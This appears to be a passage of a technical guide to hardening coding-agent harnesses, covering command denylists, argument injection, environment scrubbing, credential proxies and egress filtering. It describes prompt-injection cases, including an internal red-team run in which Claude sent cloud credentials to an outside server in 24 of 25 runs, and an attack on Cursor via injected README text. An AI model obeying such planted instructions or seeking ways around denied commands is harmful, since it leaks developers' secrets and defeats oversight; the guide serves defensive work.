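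Chen and Lin tested three possible causes of gaps in the lists and confirmed two. The first is that list writers do not know about the commands they leave out. Less widely installed programs were more likely to be gaps, although this made almost no difference for deletion. The second is that list writers deliberately leave out programs with several uses because the agent needs them for ordinary work. Programs that could perform more than one of the seven operations got past a median of 664 lists, compared with 281 for programs that could perform only one. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a program that can perform several operations has more chances to count as a gap, whatever the list writer intended.

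They rejected the idea that the missing programs have hidden abilities. Among programs whose short usage guides mention an operation, 40.1% were gaps for that operation, compared with 5.7% of the rest. An author could have found many of the missing programs by reading those guides.

Closing every gap in one of these lists would take 180 more commands on average and 603 in the worst case. A list meant to stop the agent from printing certain files needs 217 more on average, while one meant to stop it from changing permissions needs only 3. The overall average is lower than the average for printing, presumably because many lists don't target printing at all. The longer list would also need upkeep, since each newly installed program can open another gap, and it would interfere with ordinary work if it blocked those programs outright.

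The study does not cover network operations, so it does not measure how well denylists keep an agent from sending data out. It may also overstate what a list's author meant to prevent. For example, it counts a list that blocks a programming language's interpreter as an attempt to prevent several of the file operations that the interpreter can perform.

The 69.0–98.6% range is not a rate of successful attacks, because a command that no deny rule matches still goes through the rest of the gate, where the developer may refuse it. Chen and Lin argue that approval fatigue makes the developer's review a weak safeguard. A sandbox may also stop the command, but there is little evidence on how often. Rashidi's survey found no isolation paper that tested its own defence against the kind of attacker Chen and Lin assume.

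Product developers have the same difficulty as their users. In auto mode, Claude Code sends interpreters, shells and similar programs to its classifier even if an allow rule names them. Chen and Lin found that the built-in list of these programs omitted at least one standard utility that can also run arbitrary code, and they reported the omission to Anthropic.

### From a shell string to an argument array

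Much of the difficulty comes from sending commands through a shell. For many jobs, the harness can avoid the shell by starting the program directly.

To start a program on Linux, a process makes the execve system call, supplying the program's file, an array of arguments and the environment variables. Ubuntu's manual page describes the array as a series of separate strings, the first of which is by convention the program's name. When someone types a command in a terminal, the shell, rather than the kernel, interprets the text and builds this array.

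Suppose a project contains a file called `notes; draft.txt`, and the harness has a tool that counts the lines in a file by running the standard program `wc` with the option `-l`. If the tool joins the program name, option and file name into one string, it passes `wc -l notes; draft.txt` to a shell.

The shell treats an unquoted semicolon as the end of a command. It therefore starts `wc` with the array `["wc", "-l", "notes"]`, and `wc` reports that there is no file called `notes`. The shell then treats `draft.txt` as the next command and reports that it cannot find a program of that name. This does no harm here, but the shell has treated part of a file name as a command chosen by whoever named the file.

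If the tool instead calls execve itself, it supplies the array `["wc", "-l", "notes; draft.txt"]`. The kernel passes these three strings to `wc` unchanged. `wc` treats the last one as a file name and prints the number of lines in that file. The semicolon has no special meaning because no shell reads it.

Instead of passing an argument array, which needs no quoting, the tool could keep the shell and put quotation marks around the file name. That works if the quoting is right for the particular shell every time, including for names that contain quotation marks.

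An array gives no such protection if the program it starts is a shell. Codex represents every command as an array, but OpenAI notes that the array may consist of `bash`, an option and a complete script, which the shell then interprets as usual. Agents sometimes need to write scripts to use pipes and loops. Arrays help most with narrower tools, where the harness chooses the program and the model supplies only a file name, a search term or a version. The harness in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* directs the model to separate tools for reading and searching files, and leaves the shell for tasks such as tests and build commands.

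### What an array leaves open

An array keeps each argument intact, but the program that receives it still has to interpret it. Most command-line programs treat an argument that begins with a dash as an option. If the harness expects a file name or a version and an attacker can supply a value that begins with a dash, the program may treat that value as an option and behave differently. This is called argument injection, and it works without a shell.

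NVD's *CVE-2025-68144* (2025), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes a flaw in mcp-server-git, a program that provides Git tools to agents. Its tools for comparing versions and for switching between them passed values to `git` without checking them. `git` interpreted some of these values as options, which let an attacker overwrite files. The corrected version rejects any value that begins with a dash, then confirms that the value refers to something in the repository. GitLab's *CVE-2025-68144* (2025), a later copy of the advisory, gives the corrected version as 2025.12.18, one release after the one in the NVD entry.

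The same mistake appeared in a different Git server less than nine months later. According to OSV's *git-mcp-server 2.15.1 Argument Injection via Git Ref Parameters* (2026), three of that server's tools lacked the check for a leading dash, so an attacker could write files outside the repository.

File names can have the same effect when a shell expands a wildcard. The shell replaces `*` with the names of the files in the folder, and a command may read a name that begins with a dash as an option. Claude Code's Manual mode therefore does not automatically approve wildcards in commands such as `find` and `sort`, which have options that write files or run programs.

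Programs that start other programs also cause problems. A build tool may receive exactly the arguments the harness intended and then pass a line from the project's build file to a shell. Anthropic warns that an allow rule for a development environment runner, which sets up tools and then runs a command, covers any command passed to the runner. It advises allowing the runner only with a specific command, such as the one that runs the tests.

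Commands that seem only to read can start other programs, because a repository's settings can name programs to run. Claude Code asks for permission before running `git` after a change of folder, since the new folder's hooks could run. Joshi would let a Git status or log command run without a prompt only if several conditions are met, including that no option points Git to a different configuration.

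On Windows, a process normally starts a program with a single command-line string, which the new program splits into arguments itself. A library that accepts an argument array therefore has to join the arguments into a string, with quotation marks in the right places. Most programs follow a common convention for splitting the string, but batch files run through Windows' command interpreter, which has different rules.

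In April 2024, Rust's developers fixed a flaw in this step (CVE-2024-24576). Rust's standard library did not escape arguments for batch files correctly, so an attacker who controlled an argument could run other commands. Several other languages had similar problems. Since version 1.77.2, Rust's library returns an error if it cannot escape an argument safely. This is an example of failing closed, which means refusing an action when a check cannot be completed. A harness on Windows can avoid most of this risk by not passing untrusted values to batch files.

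### Narrowing the arguments

The harness can reduce these risks by giving the model fewer choices. With a fixed template, the tool's developer sets the program, the options and the order of the arguments, and the model fills in one value. For example, a tool for comparing versions might always run `["/usr/bin/git", "diff", REVISION]`, where the model supplies `REVISION`. The model then cannot choose a different program or add arguments, but its value still needs to be checked.

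Many programs accept an end-of-options marker, usually a double dash, and treat whatever follows it as an ordinary value, even if it begins with a dash. Some programs don't support the marker, and some use it differently. Git uses the double dash to separate versions from file names, so it can still read a version placed before the double dash as an option. Newer releases of Git have a separate marker, `--end-of-options`, to prevent this. Putting `./` before the name of a file in the current folder also helps, because the argument then doesn't begin with a dash.

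Typed arguments are a more general solution. The harness checks that each value has the expected type, such as a whole number, one of four permitted words, or a path inside the project. The repaired mcp-server-git requires the value to refer to something that exists in the repository. It has to check for a leading dash first, because it confirms the reference by passing the value to `git`.

An argument can have the right type and still be wrong for the task. For example, a tool that fetches web pages may receive a valid address that belongs to an internal service. *SOK* (2026), a taxonomy of attacks on the tools and data that agents use, calls this wider problem argument injection. The tool is genuine and the agent is allowed to use it, but nothing connects the argument to what the developer asked for. Checking the type does not solve this, so the tool needs limits on where it can connect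 or what it can change.

The template above gives the full path of `git` so that the harness doesn't have to search for the program. execve takes the path of the file to run, but related functions search the folders listed in the PATH environment variable, according to CS50's copy of the Linux manual. If the agent can write to one of the first folders on that list, hostile code could put a file called `git` there, and the harness would run it instead of the real program. A full path prevents this as long as the sandbox keeps the program's folder read-only. `git` may look up other programs through PATH, so the harness should also set that variable to a fixed value.

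### What command rules are still good for

Command rules are worth keeping alongside the sandbox, even though denylists fail easily. They can still catch ordinary accidents, such as an unwanted `git push` to a server that the sandbox lets the agent reach.

Such mistakes may be fairly common. Rashidi cites a measurement in which agents took harmless but unrequested actions at rates of up to 17.1%, and found no access-control paper that addressed the problem. It is unknown how many of those actions a command rule would have caught.

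The harness's own tools are another reason to keep the permission rules. Claude Code's file-reading tool runs inside the harness, not as a separate command. According to University of Vermont guidance, the permission rules apply to this tool but the sandbox's file limits do not. If a developer hides the login key only from sandboxed commands, the agent can still read it with this tool. A secret file needs both kinds of protection, because a rule against reading it covers Claude Code's own tools and the commands Claude Code recognises, but not a script that opens the file itself.

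Testing also makes rules work better. Codex lets a rule include examples of commands that should match and commands that should not, and checks them when it loads the rule. One of OpenAI's examples shows that a rule for a series of words does not match if an option comes between them. When an allow rule fails to match in this way, the result is an extra prompt, but when a deny rule fails, the command gets past the rule.

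The wording of a refusal may matter too. OpenAI recommends that a rule forbidding a command include an alternative, such as a different search program. Joshi argues that a bare "denied" encourages the model to look for a way around the rule, and that the message should name who or what refused. Joshi leaves open whether better wording stops models from trying the same action in another form.

Command rules and argument arrays do not confine hostile code. Wang and Zheng describe inspecting a program's name and arguments as a signal and "not a containment boundary", because hostile code can rename a tool or include its own version. Sandlock can still use the signal to decide when to tighten the kernel's limits, as long as the arguments cannot change between inspection and use.

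In the unfamiliar library with the failing test, the gate would probably catch the README's instruction if the model followed it literally. A command that uploads settings to an unknown server is unlikely to be on the allowlist, so the developer would see a prompt. The developer would be more likely to read it if routine commands had not already produced fifty others. If the same instruction is in a test file, the gate checks only `npm test`, which the developer may have allowed days ago.

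## Environment variables and credentials

The developer's cloud credential is in an environment variable, so a hostile install script can read it without opening a file or starting a suspicious program.

### How a child process gets its parent's variables

When a process starts another program, it passes that program a list of environment variables along with the argument array. It can pass any list, but most programs pass on their own list. A key that the developer sets in the terminal therefore goes to the harness, then to the package manager and then to every install script.

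Developers put keys in environment variables because many command-line tools read credentials from variables with agreed names, and because a key stored there can be replaced without editing code. Claude Code reads its API key from `ANTHROPIC_API_KEY`. Anthropic's *Environment variables* explains that Claude Code also copies any variables in its settings files into its own environment, and child processes inherit them.

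Ideally a developer's machine would hold only test credentials. It often holds live ones because, as eve.gd's *claude code can consume transmit and compromise your env files* (2026) explains, smaller services may have no test mode, and building a local imitation of one takes a lot of time and can still miss unusual cases.

### Removing suspicious names or starting empty

Harnesses scrub the environment in two ways. Some use a denylist, removing variables that appear from their names to hold secrets and passing on the rest. Others use an allowlist, starting with an empty environment and adding a short list of variables that commands need.

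Suppose a team's JavaScript project installs one package from a private registry and runs its tests against a database. The developer's terminal has eight environment variables. One harness removes every variable whose name contains KEY, SECRET or TOKEN, and another keeps only `PATH` and `HOME`.

| Variable | What it holds | Name filter | Short list |
|---|---|---|---|
| `PATH` | Folders to search for programs | Kept | Kept |
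| `HOME` | Location of the home folder | Kept | Kept |
| `NODE_ENV` | The word "test" | Kept | Removed; tests may run with the wrong settings |
| `HTTPS_PROXY` | Address of the egress proxy | Kept | Removed; package installation fails |
| `CACHE_KEY` | A harmless label for stored build results | Removed; the build starts from scratch | Removed; the build starts from scratch |
| `DATABASE_URL` | Database address, including a password | **Kept** | Removed; database tests fail |
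| `AWS_SECRET_ACCESS_KEY` | Cloud credential | Removed | Removed |
| `NODE_AUTH_TOKEN` | Token for the private registry | Removed; the private package fails to install | Removed; the private package fails to install |

The name filter passes on the database password because nothing in the name `DATABASE_URL` suggests a secret. The short list removes all three secrets but breaks more of the build. Those failures are usually easy to notice, and the developer can fix three of them by adding `NODE_ENV`, `HTTPS_PROXY` and `CACHE_KEY` to the list. A secret that gets past a name filter causes no error, which is a good reason to prefer the short list.

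The other two failures are harder to fix because the commands need a secret. The developer can set `DATABASE_URL` to a throwaway database whose password works nowhere else. For the private package, the developer can supply a token that only allows downloads and withdraw it before the tests run. Any install script that runs before then can still read the token.

Bernstein, a program that runs several kinds of coding agent, uses the short-list method. According to Bernstein's *env isolation*, each agent gets a basic set of variables plus the keys for its own model provider, such as `OPENAI_API_KEY` for Codex. The agent's commands can inherit those keys unless the agent's harness removes them from the environment first.

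### The settings in Codex and Claude Code

To avoid leaks, Codex's `shell_environment_policy` settings can start from an empty environment (`inherit = "none"`) or a trimmed one (`"core"`), according to OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration*. The developer can then exclude variables by name pattern, keep only those on a list, or set values directly. A built-in filter removes variables whose names contain KEY, SECRET or TOKEN before the developer's patterns apply.

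According to *Codex CLI Shell Environment Policy* (2026), a third-party guide, Codex by default inherits every environment variable and then applies its built-in filter. The filter checks variable names, so `DATABASE_URL` would get through. Codex once passed only a core set of variables by default, so a developer who depends on a particular behaviour should set it explicitly. The guide also warns that when the filter removes a credential a tool needs, the tool reports only "authentication failed", with no sign that Codex removed anything. Adding the name to the list of variables to keep doesn't restore the credential, because the filter runs first.

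According to *Claude Code Sandboxing*, commands that Claude Code runs inherit its full environment by default, even in the sandbox. Setting `CLAUDE_CODE_SUBPROCESS_ENV_SCRUB` to 1 strips API keys, tokens and other recognised credentials from child processes' environments. claude-howto's *security hardening* notes that Claude Code's own process keeps these credentials.

A newer setting, `sandbox.credentials`, lets the developer name files and variables to protect. The developer blog Arrange Act Assert dates it to version 2.1.187. In "deny" mode, Claude Code blocks reads of the file or unsets the variable before each sandboxed command. In "mask" mode, the command receives a placeholder, and a proxy later substitutes the real value. The setting protects credentials only from sandboxed commands, and the sandbox is off by default. Hooks and local tool servers run outside the sandbox with the developer's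 full access.

A developer can also remove secrets from the environment before starting the harness, so that hooks and tool servers never inherit them. Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup* does this with a wrapper that removes variables such as the AWS and GitHub credentials and then starts Claude Code. The setup also uses a sandbox, permission rules and forced confirmations.

### Variables that change what a program does

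Some variables, such as `PATH`, contain no secret but can change which code runs. On Linux, `LD_PRELOAD` lists libraries that the system loads into most programs as they start. A filter that removes variables with secret-looking names lets both through.

Other variables determine where data goes. `HTTPS_PROXY` holds the address of the proxy that many programs use, and `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL` holds the address where Claude Code sends its model requests. If an attacker could change `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL`, the developer's API key might go to the attacker's server. Codex has an equivalent setting, but OpenAI doesn't let a project's own configuration change it, even if the developer trusts the project. Settings files can also determine where data goes. NVIDIA warns that an attacker who can write to the settings files of Git or the download program curl can change the addresses in them.

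In January 2026, the AI code editor Cursor fixed a flaw that involved such variables (CVE-2026-22708). Its approval check overlooked some shell built-ins, which are commands the shell runs itself without starting a program, including some that set variables. As Docker explains, text in a README, a dependency or an issue comment could get the agent to change a variable without a prompt. When the developer then approved a normally harmless command such as `git branch`, it ran the attacker's code, because Git reads a variable to choose the program that displays its output.

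The attack worked even when the developer's allowlist was empty. @IT's *人が「承認」した無害なコマンドでAIが乗っ取られる コードエディタCursorを襲った“2行の攻撃”*, a Japanese account of the case, says that Cursor now requires approval for anything its parser cannot classify. A harness can also start every command in a new shell with fixed variables, so that one command's changes don't affect the next. This doesn't protect against a command that sets its own variables, such as `FOO=bar npm test`. Claude Code does not automatically approve such commands, even if they will run in the sandbox.

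### Where scrubbing does not reach

Scrubbing environment variables has no effect on credentials in files. Codex can store its login in `auth.json`, cloud tools often keep their credentials in the home folder, and many projects have a `.env` file in the project folder. Hiding the home folder doesn't protect the `.env` file, because the agent needs access to the project folder. Arrange Act Assert points out that mounting the project read-only doesn't help either, since the agent can still read every file. Anthropic suggests copying only the necessary source files into the sandbox.

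An SSH agent is a background program, unrelated to coding agents, that holds login keys and uses them on request. Other programs find its Unix domain socket through the variable `SSH_AUTH_SOCK`. Docker Sandboxes, which runs coding agents in microVMs, forwards this socket by default, although the newest kind of add-on must request it. According to Docker's *Manage credentials*, processes in the sandbox can request signatures but cannot copy the key. Hostile code could therefore log in to other servers as the developer while the sandbox is running, if the network policy allows the connection. Removing the variable hides only the socket's location, so a sandbox that doesn't need SSH should leave out the socket too.

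On Linux, a process can usually use `/proc` to read the environment variables that another process under the same account started with. If the harness received its model key in a variable, a copy of the key remains readable in `/proc` even after the harness removes it from the command's environment. A sandbox with its own process list and `/proc` hides that copy.

On a cloud machine, a command may be able to get temporary credentials from the metadata service without reading an environment variable or a file, so network rules have to block that request. Anthropic also recommends giving the agent's cloud account as few permissions as possible, which limits the damage if the rules fail.

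### A proxy that adds the credential

A stronger design keeps the secret outside the sandbox, so hostile code inside cannot read it. NVIDIA recommends this kind of secret injection over sharing credentials through environment variables, and OpenAI gives similar advice about credentials for third-party services.

A command in the sandbox sends its request with no credential or with a placeholder. A proxy outside the sandbox looks up the credential for the request's destination, writes it into the request's header, and forwards the request. In Docker Sandboxes, for example, the command receives only a placeholder such as `proxy-managed`, while the real key normally stays in the operating system's password store.

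A program that connects to a website over HTTPS encrypts its request before the request reaches the proxy, so the proxy cannot add anything to it. Claude Code can send its model requests to the proxy unencrypted, and the proxy then adds the key and makes the encrypted connection itself. For other services, one of the two options Anthropic describes is a tool that passes the agent's request to a service outside the sandbox, which then makes the authenticated connection.

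The other option is a proxy that decrypts the traffic, changes it and encrypts it again. Programs in the sandbox must trust certificates that the proxy issues, so anyone who obtained the proxy's signing key could impersonate websites to those programs. Cloudflare's *Secure credential injection and dynamic egress policies for Sandboxes* (2026) describes a system that creates a separate, temporary signing key for each sandbox and never places it inside. The operator can also replace a service's credential outside the sandbox, and the next request uses the new one.

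This design doesn't suit every credential. Docker's proxy replaces custom placeholders only in the headers of web requests, so it cannot supply a password for a direct database connection. Requests to Amazon's cloud services carry a signature calculated from the secret key, so a proxy would also have to sign them. Some add-ons for Docker Sandboxes can pass a real login token into the sandbox, which removes part of the protection.

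Hiding a credential from an agent does not prevent the agent from using it. If a proxy attaches a GitHub token to every request the agent makes to GitHub, the agent can delete a branch without being able to read the token. Cloudflare's basic example works this way, although an operator could add further checks.

### Anthropic's git proxy

Anthropic's proxy for Claude Code on the web, which the company released in October 2025, also checks what the agent is trying to do. Each session runs in a sandbox in the cloud, and the real GitHub token stays outside. Anthropic describes how the proxy handles Git operations:

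1. The Git program in the sandbox connects to the proxy and logs in with a scoped credential, which Anthropic created for this purpose.
2. The proxy verifies the credential.
3. The proxy checks the contents of the operation, including the repository and the branch. For example, it can ensure that a push goes only to the branch configured for the session.
4. If the checks pass, the proxy attaches the real token and sends the request to GitHub.

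Hostile code that steals the scoped credential cannot use it to log in to GitHub directly. The credential works only with the proxy, which still checks the repository and branch. If an agent misreads an instruction and tries to push to someone else's branch, the push should fail at the third step.

The check doesn't test whether the code is good. A hijacked agent could push a back door to the permitted branch, or commit a secret there for anyone with access to the repository to read. Someone still has to review the branch before merging it.

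### The flaw in Docker Sandboxes

A credential proxy also has to send each secret to the right place. On 30 November 2026, Docker released Docker Sandboxes 0.55.0 to fix a flaw (CVE-2026-136998) where the proxy could send a developer's API key to a server that the developer had never approved. Peyton Kennedy of the security company Endor Labs had found the flaw.

The flaw involved third-party kits, packages that set up an agent's sandbox or add capabilities to an existing one. When a kit needs a credential, the developer approves the service, such as Anthropic, and the domains that may receive the key. Docker saves this approval. According to its documentation from before the fix, Docker would prompt the developer again if a kit requested domains outside that approval.

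In practice that check was missing. According to IT之家's *请升级：Docker 沙箱曝泄密漏洞，影响 OpenAI、GitHub 等 AI 服务* (2026), a Chinese report on the findings, later runs checked only whether the developer had approved the service. If an update to the kit replaced the destination with an attacker's server, the proxy sent the real key there without prompting the developer. The log recorded the connection as allowed but did not mention the key.

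The network allowlist probably helped little. In Docker's example kit, one file specifies both the domain that receives the key and the domains the sandbox may contact, so a malicious update could presumably have changed both.

The flaw affected versions from 0.43.0 onwards and 13 built-in services, including Anthropic, OpenAI and GitHub. An attacker first had to control a kit that the developer had already approved. PCQuest reports that the demonstration used a test Anthropic credential and that the published findings do not confirm widespread exploitation. The attack did not require an escape from the microVM, because the proxy outside it released the key.

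Version 0.55.0 checks the destination against the domains the developer approved, separately for API keys and OAuth logins. It treats an approval that lists no domains as missing, so the check fails closed.

A credential proxy must therefore bind each secret to its destination and check that binding every time it adds the secret, because the kit can change after the developer approves it. The list of approved destinations must be kept where neither the sandbox nor the kit can edit it. The proxy should also verify the destination's certificate, so that an attacker cannot collect the secret just by changing the DNS answer. If the proxy follows redirects itself, it must check each new destination before sending the secret again.

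The log should record which credential the proxy added and where the proxy sent it, but not the secret itself. Without that record, a developer who used an affected version with a third-party kit cannot easily tell whether a key went to the wrong server, so replacing the key is safer.

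## How outbound traffic is forced through a filter

Keeping credentials outside the sandbox doesn't protect the source code, which the agent needs, or a secret the developer has forgotten about, so the harness also has to control where commands can send data.

*How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal Anthropic exercise from February 2026 in which a researcher tricked an employee into starting Claude Code with a malicious prompt. Among ordinary set-up steps, the prompt included an instruction to read the Amazon cloud credentials file and send its contents to an outside server. Claude did so in 24 of 25 repeat runs. The instruction came from the user, so Claude had little reason to suspect it. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file access and outbound traffic protect reliably in such a case.

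### Asking programs to use a proxy, and leaving them no choice

The easiest way to filter traffic is to set `HTTPS_PROXY` and similar environment variables. Tools such as curl, npm and pip then send their requests through the proxy, but most database drivers ignore the variables, as does the standard `fetch()` function in Node.js unless the developer changes a setting added in version 24. Hostile code can also ignore them and connect directly, so the variables alone filter only programs that use them.

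A sandbox can remove every route except the one through the proxy. On Linux, Claude Code starts each sandboxed command in a network namespace that has no connection to the developer's network. On macOS, Seatbelt by default blocks every connection except the one to the proxy. Claude Code still sets the proxy variables, but a program that ignores them gets no connection.

This also breaks some legitimate programs. A database driver in the sandbox that does not use the proxy cannot reach a remote database, even if the developer has put its hostname on the allowlist. The error is misleading because it usually reports an unreachable network or a failed name lookup. A program that uses the proxy but requests a forbidden host receives a 403 response, the standard web code for a refusal. These different errors help a developer tell whether to change the allowlist or the program's proxy settings.

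Only TCP connections can leave Claude Code's sandbox, so network tests such as ping fail, as does HTTP/3, which runs over UDP. Claude Code tunnels Git over SSH through the proxy, but on macOS the tunnel cannot log in to the proxy, so the operation fails.

If a program cannot use the proxy, Anthropic suggests running it outside the sandbox, with a prompt before each run. The program then has no network filter or file limits. The proxy also doesn't cover Claude Code's own tool for fetching web pages. That tool, like the file-reading tool, follows only the permission rules, so a developer who wants to block a domain completely has to block it in both the proxy's filter and the permission rules.

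### One HTTPS request from the sandbox

HTTPS encrypts web traffic with the TLS (Transport Layer Security) protocol. Suppose npm, the JavaScript package manager, is running in Claude Code's sandbox on Linux and needs a package from `registry.npmjs.org`.

1. npm reads `HTTPS_PROXY` and connects to a port on the sandbox's own loopback address. This works because the connection stays inside the sandbox.
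2. A small relay program called socat passes the data to a Unix domain socket. The socket is a file that the harness has made available in the sandbox, so it works without a network. The proxy is at the other end, outside the sandbox.
3. npm sends the proxy a CONNECT request, which is a line of unencrypted text that names `registry.npmjs.org` and port 443.
4. The proxy compares the hostname with the lists of allowed and denied domains.
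5. If the domain is allowed, the proxy looks up its address, connects to the registry and tells npm that the connection is ready.
6. npm sets up TLS with the registry through this connection and checks the registry's certificate, a signed file that proves the server's identity. The proxy copies the encrypted data in both directions without being able to read it.

The allowlist starts empty, so on first use the proxy finds no entry for the registry at step 4. npm waits while Claude Code prompts the developer, who can allow the host for the current session or permanently. The `strictAllowlist` setting makes the proxy refuse unlisted hosts without prompting. In the mode that skips permission prompts, the proxy lets unlisted hosts through unless the developer or an administrator has locked the list, so the filter can block very little even when it is running.

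In auto mode, Claude names the unlisted hosts that a command needs, and the classifier reviews them together with the command. An approved host is open only to that command, and only while it runs. This is narrower than a session-wide approval, which could, for example, leave a package registry open to tests that run after an installation has finished.

The same design works with stronger isolation. Anthropic describes a container with no network, where the operator mounts the proxy's Unix socket inside the container. A virtual machine can use a vsock instead, which is a direct channel to its host.

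### A firewall that admits only the proxy

A firewall can also force traffic through a proxy. The sandbox keeps a network connection, but the operator adds one rule that allows connections to the proxy's address and port and another that blocks all other outbound traffic. In a cloud, the operator can also put the agent's machine on a private network with no internet gateway.

The firewall design is easier to get wrong than an empty network namespace, because it starts with a working network connection that the rules have to close. On Linux, the older iptables tool manages IPv4 and IPv6 separately, so an administrator who writes rules only for IPv4 may leave IPv6 open. The agent must also be unable to change the rules. If they are inside a container where the agent has administrator rights over the network, hostile code can delete them.

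A firewall is useful where namespaces are unavailable. Claude Code's sandbox does not run on native Windows, but Grida's notes on the open-source package behind it, *Sandbox Runtime (srt)*, describe an early Windows version. This version runs commands under a separate local account and blocks outbound traffic with the Windows Filtering Platform, which Windows firewalls are built on. The separate account presumably lets the rules apply to the agent's commands and not to the developer's other programs.

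*httpjail* (Willison, 2025) describes an experimental tool of the same name that combines both approaches. Ammar Bandukwala of the software company Coder wrote it to run a single program, such as a coding agent, behind a filtering proxy. The tool sets the proxy variables, and on Linux it adds firewall rules that deny other network access. It can also start a Docker container that can reach only the proxy. When Willison ran Codex with access only to `chatgpt.com`, the model worked normally and its attempts to fetch other sites failed at the proxy. By default, however, that early version permitted all DNS traffic, which leaves a path out of the sandbox that bypasses the proxy.

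Firewall rules can also redirect connections to a transparent proxy instead of blocking them. Programs don't have to be configured to use a transparent proxy, so it works even with those that ignore the proxy variables. But these programs never send a CONNECT request, so the proxy has to get the intended hostname another way.

### What the filter can read

The information available to a filter depends on where it examines the traffic. The table's example is a request to an imaginary registry for a package called `shop-ui`.

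| What the filter examines | What it can read | In this example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network packets | IP address, port and protocol | 203.0.113.7, port 443 | Unrelated sites can share an address |
| CONNECT or SOCKS request | Usually the hostname, and the port | `registry.example`, port 443 | The encrypted request stays hidden |
| TLS greeting | Server name | `registry.example` | The program can omit, hide or falsify the name |
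| Decrypted request | Method, path, headers and contents | `GET /packages/shop-ui` | The sandbox must trust the proxy's certificates |

A firewall that filters only by address is usually too coarse for websites. Many sites use a content delivery network, a company that serves pages for thousands of customers from shared addresses. If the registry and an attacker's site use the same network, a rule that permits the registry's address may also permit the attacker's site. The rule would also block the installation whenever the registry moved to a new address. Address rules work better for a company server with a fixed address, or for blocking whole ranges of internal addresses.

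CONNECT gives the proxy a hostname to check. SOCKS, an older and more general proxy protocol, can carry any TCP connection, and its requests can contain either a hostname or an IP address. If a program looks up the name itself and sends only the address, the proxy cannot apply a hostname rule. A sandbox without DNS largely avoids this, because programs there have to leave name lookups to the proxy.

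With either kind of request, a filter can allow `registry.example` and refuse everything else, but the request does not show what the program then does there. The filter may be unable to distinguish downloading a package from publishing one.

The TLS greeting, the first message a program sends to set up encryption, normally includes the server's name in readable form, because the server may hold certificates for many sites and has to choose the right one. A transparent proxy can check this name, but the program chooses the name and the destination address separately, so hostile code could put a permitted name in a greeting that it sends to a different server. To prevent this, the proxy should ignore the program's chosen address, look up the name itself and connect to the resulting address.

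A newer extension, Encrypted Client Hello, hides the real server name from anyone between the program and the server. A filter that relies on the greeting can then read only a substitute name, often the content delivery network's. The cautious policy is to refuse greetings that use the extension or contain no name, although this breaks programs that depend on such greetings.

A proxy that receives CONNECT requests can also read the client's first TLS message and check that it contains the same hostname as the request. By default, Claude Code's built-in proxy allows or blocks each connection based on the hostname in the program's request and does not inspect the TLS traffic that follows.

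### What decryption costs

A proxy that decrypts traffic can apply much more specific rules. The developer could allow the `GET` requests that fetch packages from the registry and refuse the `PUT` requests that publish them. In httpjail, a rule can be a short piece of JavaScript or a separate program that examines each request. Anthropic uses a decrypting proxy in Claude Cowork, its agent for general office work. The proxy reads requests to Anthropic's service and passes only those that carry the session token issued to the agent's virtual machine. A hostname filter could not separate the permitted requests from the forbidden ones, because both go to the same host.

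As with a proxy that adds credentials, programs in the sandbox must trust the proxy's certificates. The proxy signs a certificate in the registry's name, and npm accepts it if the developer has added the proxy to the sandbox's list of trusted certificate authorities.

npm then has no way to check the real registry's certificate, so the proxy has to do so. The proxy also handles passwords, tokens and source code in readable form, which makes it a valuable target.

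Decryption also breaks some programs. Java, Node.js and many Python programs have their own lists of trusted certificate authorities, so adding the proxy to the operating system's list may not be enough. Some programs accept only a particular certificate. Others prove their own identity with a certificate, which the proxy cannot do for them unless it has the matching key. Go programs that fail to verify certificates under Seatbelt need an extra setting to work with a decrypting proxy. Anthropic's name for it is `enableWeakerNetworkIsolation`, and turning it on does weaken the sandbox's network isolation.

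Claude Code's built-in proxy has an experimental option to decrypt traffic so that it can substitute masked credentials, but it does not filter the contents. A developer who wants content rules has to supply a separate proxy. Claude Code's domain lists, approval prompts and checks for local addresses do not apply to traffic through that proxy, so it has to provide all of them itself. Claude Code uses separate ports for web and SOCKS traffic, and a command can connect to either. A developer who replaces only one proxy should not expect the other one's domain lists to limit traffic through the replacement.

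For a single developer, a hostname filter with a short allowlist is probably the better starting point. Decryption is more worthwhile when the agent must use a service that accepts uploads from anyone, or when the proxy needs to decrypt traffic anyway to add credentials.

### How to match a hostname

A hostname filter checks whether a requested name matches an entry on its list. A hostname consists of labels separated by dots, with the most general label on the right. The owner of `example.com` controls every label to its left, such as `api` in `api.example.com`.

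The filter should first convert every domain name to one standard form, because a denylist entry can otherwise miss a different spelling of the same name. DNS ignores case, a full name may end with a dot, and names with non-ASCII characters have an equivalent ASCII form. IP addresses can also be written in several ways, so the filter should recognise them as addresses and convert or reject the unusual forms.

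The filter should then compare whole labels, starting from the right, rather than check only whether the requested text ends with `example.com`. The table compares the two methods for the entry `*.example.com`, where the asterisk stands for one or more labels.

| Requested name | Text ending | Whole labels |
|---|---|---|
| `api.example.com` | Allowed | Allowed |
| `API.Example.com.` | Refused by mistake | Allowed, after conversion |
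| `example.com` | Allowed | Refused; needs its own entry |
| `notexample.com` | **Allowed by mistake** | Refused |

Anyone can register a name like `notexample.com`, so the last mistake gives an attacker a permitted destination.

Products differ in how they interpret wildcards. GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox*, which describes how GitLab runs its own agents in Anthropic's runtime, lists both `gitlab.com` and `*.gitlab.com`. Vaughan's *Codex CLI Network Proxy* (2026) gives an example Codex policy that uses a single asterisk for GitHub's subdomains and a double asterisk for Google's. The same entry may allow more or fewer hosts in a different harness, so a developer who copies a list from one to another should test it.

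In Claude Code's sandbox, a wildcard can replace the labels at the start of a name or stand alone to match every host. An entry such as `example.*` has no effect on sandboxed commands, which is sensible because a stranger could register `example` under another ending. In a permission rule, however, the same entry still matches for the tool that fetches web pages. Even a correctly placed wildcard allows connections to any name created beneath the domain, including names created by strangers if the service gives each customer a subdomain.

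In Claude Code, an allowlist entry without a port allows every port on that host, so the developer should add `:443` if the agent needs only the website.

Some entries are ambiguous because colons separate the parts of an IPv6 address and also separate an address from its port. For example, `::1:443` could be a complete address or the address `::1` with port 443. If an ambiguous entry is on a denylist, Claude Code blocks every reading it can parse. On an allowlist, it uses the narrower reading with a port or drops the entry. This follows the same principle as Joshi's proposal for reading commands. However, a denylist entry that Claude Code cannot parse at all blocks nothing. The `claude doctor` command warns about entries with unreliable spellings.

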